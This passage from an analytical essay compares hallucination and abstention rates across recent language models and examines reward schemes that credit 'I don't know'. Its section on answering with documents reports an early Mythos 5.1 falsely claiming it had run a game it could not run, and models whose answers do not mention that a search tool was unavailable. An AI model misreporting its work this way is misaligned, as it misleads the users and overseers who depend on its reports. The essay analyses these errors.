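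Suppose a successor knows the answers to 20 more questions in every hundred but guesses just as readily on the rest. It gets 77% right, and of the remaining 23% it answers 86% wrongly, which is 0.86 × 23 ≈ 20% of all questions. Wrong answers have fallen by almost half, but the hallucination rate is still 86%. That rate depends mostly on how often a model guesses when it can't recall the answer, whereas accuracy depends mostly on how much it can recall.

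The table applies the same arithmetic to other recent models. Most rows are calculated from two published figures, so rounding can put the calculated values off by a point or two, and those in the last column by more.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
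| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AA-Omniscience | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience | 55% | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | Google's questions without search | 56% | 31% | 13% | 70% |

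The first two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy. The figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis ranked first and second, are from August. 100Q-Hard is an internal Anthropic test, and its figures come from Anthropic's charts, as reported in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The last row is from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

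Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon, with about nine more correct answers per hundred questions, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Carbon has the higher net score, 54 to 46, because it declined to answer so often.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate on the revised test, at 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. But it isn't among the top three for net score, so it can have got no more than about 48% right and must have declined or partly answered about half. In August the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters. A model that small can't answer most of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of those it couldn't.

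Overall, the best models have improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero and the highest score was 13. Less than a year later, the highest score was 54, on a version of the test without the easiest questions.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Size seems to matter more for accuracy than for abstention. xAI's Grok 4 ranked first for accuracy when the test came out, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this might be due to its size, which Elon Musk had put at three trillion parameters. Anthropic's models did well on net score because they gave fewer wrong answers when they lacked the right one. Ravichander and colleagues had similarly found that size made almost no difference to how often Llama 2 models supplied references for false claims.

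Two Gemini models differ greatly in how readily they guess but little in knowledge. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55%. Gemini 3 Pro's net score of 13 at release implies that it answered roughly 43% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 43% is approximate because it combines scores taken four months apart, but a drop this large without a gain in accuracy must mean that the newer model declined to answer many questions on which the older one guessed.

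By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was 57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. If the two models had about the same knowledge, the extra answers must have been right about half the time, the rate at which answering and declining have the same expected net score.

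A change in the prompt can have an even larger effect. The research institute Epoch AI runs a different set of 1,000 short factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 used to decline 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction that calls the test "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong. Its *SimpleQA Verified* reports that the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1% across the models tested again. The models had the same knowledge with either prompt, so how often they declined had depended on their interpretation of what the user wanted.

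OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, and finds that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason. But the card doesn't divide Astra's answers into right, wrong and declined, so the improvement could come from more correct answers or just from fewer claims. The test also favours any newer model to some extent, because the conversations were chosen for older models' mistakes.

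### Training with a reward for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argued that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, but they did not change the scoring and retrain a model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did both on a small scale, with Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion). The models were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a key. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. The reward for "I don't know", r, varied between training runs.

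For a model whose answer has a probability c of being right, answering has an expected reward of c − (1 − c). Answering therefore pays only if

c > (1 + r)/2

The main test was MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The prompt included an instruction to answer only if certain. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

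| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

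The models responded to the incentive much as one would expect from the arithmetic. With four real options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so at a reward of −0.5 declining is never better than guessing, and neither model declined. Granite's collapse at a reward of 0.3 also makes sense, because it was right less than half the time. Answering every question would have given it a negative score, while declining every question gave it 0.3 per question.

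Qwen's results don't support Jha and colleagues' claim that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, consistently reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. At −0.25, Qwen gave no fewer wrong answers than before training, and at 0 it gave about as many wrong answers but fewer right ones. Wrong answers fell sharply only at 0.3, by 17 percentage points, and right answers fell by just as much, to 48.0%. That is 19.5 points below the 67.5% that the untrained model got right without the "I don't know" option.

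Even so, Qwen tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong. If it had declined 41% of the questions at random and answered the rest as accurately as it did without the option to decline, it would have got about 40% right and 19% wrong, instead of 48% and 10%. The test set had only about 100 questions, though, so a difference of less than about 10 points between two rows could easily be chance.

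Granite did not learn to abstain on a set of open-ended competition mathematics problems. It wrote "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, and never after training with a reward of −0.25. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a response that the model sometimes produces, and with eight attempts per problem, Granite would hardly ever have produced this one. Wrong answers still fell from 50% to 34%, because the model got better at mathematics.

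To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples that included "I don't know", then applied the rewards. They tried two ways of choosing these examples:

- When they gave 30% of the questions this label at random, Granite ended with 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% declined on the mathematics problems.
- When they gave the label to the questions that Granite had got wrong, it ended with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% declined.

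Random labels worked better. This is surprising because Kang and colleagues found that models learn when to decline from which questions carry the label. Jha and colleagues attribute the result to the proportions. After the second kind of fine-tuning, about 60% of Granite's answers were "I don't know", and the later training could not reverse this. Only 39% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with half before any of this training, so it had become less accurate as well as less likely to answer.

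The experiment is good evidence that rewards control how often a model guesses, but weak evidence that they can remove errors without losing many right answers. The earlier experiment by Gekhman and colleagues removed far more errors for each right answer lost, although it changed the fine-tuning labels instead of the reward.

### Who scores tests this way

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. In September 2026 it was one of ten tests in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. Including it comes close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty inside the scores that developers compete on. The index also included Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests they criticised for giving abstention no credit.

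Artificial Analysis also penalizes unsupported statements. In its version of a legal benchmark with 120 tasks, graders check each piece of work against the source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

Google's scoring is milder. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed duplicates and wrong answers from a set of questions by OpenAI, and kept 1,000. This is the set that Epoch AI uses. Their score, F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right:

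F1 = 2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions)

On average, one more guess with probability c of being right adds 2c to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever c is greater than half of F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score when the test came out, 55.6%. At that level, a guess improves the score if it has more than about a 28% chance of being right. The scoring therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are probably wrong.

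Epoch AI, by contrast, counts only right answers and now tells models to guess. This suits its purpose of comparing what models know, because a model that declines 82% of the questions reveals little about what it knows. But a developer who trained a model to do well on this version would be training it to guess.

Anthropic reports net scores for its own models, so a new Claude model won't look better merely because it guesses more. But a company can publish net scores without rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning.

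### Answering with documents

If missing facts cause an error, supplying them should remove it. In the 2026 study of scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles, supplying the profiles removed most of the errors. The profiles were short and always contained the answer, which may not be true of search results. Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists, also reports that search tools helped on Google's benchmark.

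Models given a document still make errors, but of a different kind. Hacks/Hackers reports that models score only 62% to 74% on the part of Google's benchmark that tests whether answers stay faithful to a supplied document. Even the most accurate model in *MemoReason* made some mistakes about real Wikipedia articles when given the text. The remaining errors occur because the model misreads or ignores the document, or because the document itself is misleading, as Mallen and colleagues found for popular subjects.

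A model may also behave as if it had looked something up when it hadn't. OpenAI tested its models on tasks that would normally require a search, with the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer omitted that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers omitted this about ten times as often as Astra's.

Anthropic describes a related case from an early version of Mythos 5.1. The model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run the game. The researchers used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, and its descriptions at that point in the text included that the model "never actually ran it". Another trained model writes these descriptions, so they may be wrong, and this is a single example. If the description is accurate,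 neither a missing fact nor a misleading association caused the false statement. The case is closer to Tülu 3's invented program output, which Murray and colleagues traced to fine-tuning data.

Newer models seem to make fewer errors of this kind. In about 4,100 simulated sessions judged by Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models.

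### Matching the results to the accounts

The rise in accuracy fits the view that rare facts cause hallucinations, since a model that stores more of them has fewer gaps to fill, but it doesn't show that size caused the improvement. Developers seldom publish a model's size or training text, and a new generation usually changes both, along with the fine-tuning and the amount of reasoning. Some benchmark questions may also have leaked into the training text, as Epoch AI suspects happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Leakage is less of a concern on AA-Omniscience, because 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions.

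The large changes in abstention support Kalai and colleagues' view that models guess partly because of incentives, as well as the view that fine-tuning teaches them a habit of answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched its predecessor's accuracy while giving about half as many wrong answers, and Jha and colleagues could move a model from never declining to always declining by changing one number. These results show that training can control guessing. It is less clear whether benchmark scores made developers' models guess in the first place, because nobody outside the companies knows which rewards they used.

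Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to about 5% of all questions, or 7% of those it answered, so strong but false associations can't have caused more errors than that on this test. The limit could be higher on questions where a misleading association is likely, such as those about similar scientists. No one can yet check whether large models are especially prone to overshadowing, as Zhang and colleagues found in models trained on one small dataset. That would require sorting a frontier model's remaining errors by how often each wrong answer appears with the subject in its training text.

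Most of these tests give the model no source, so they largely don't address the account based on human-written examples. Anthropic's finding about misrepresented files does concern unsupported statements, but the company changed too much between models for anyone to attribute the result to better training examples.

These comparisons also depend on what each test counts. OpenAI marks an answer to its original SimpleQA questions as wrong if any part of it contradicts the key, even if the model hedges that part. Artificial Analysis groups partly right answers with declined ones, while Anthropic has no such category. Results also vary with a model's settings. The August figures imply a hallucination rate of about 62% for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, but The Decoder reported 50%. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives the first a net score of 57 on the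 public AA-Omniscience questions, while Artificial Analysis gives the second 46. That 11-point difference is larger than the gap between the two best models in the current ranking. Fable's safeguards pass some questions to weaker models, and the two companies may have used different versions of the test.
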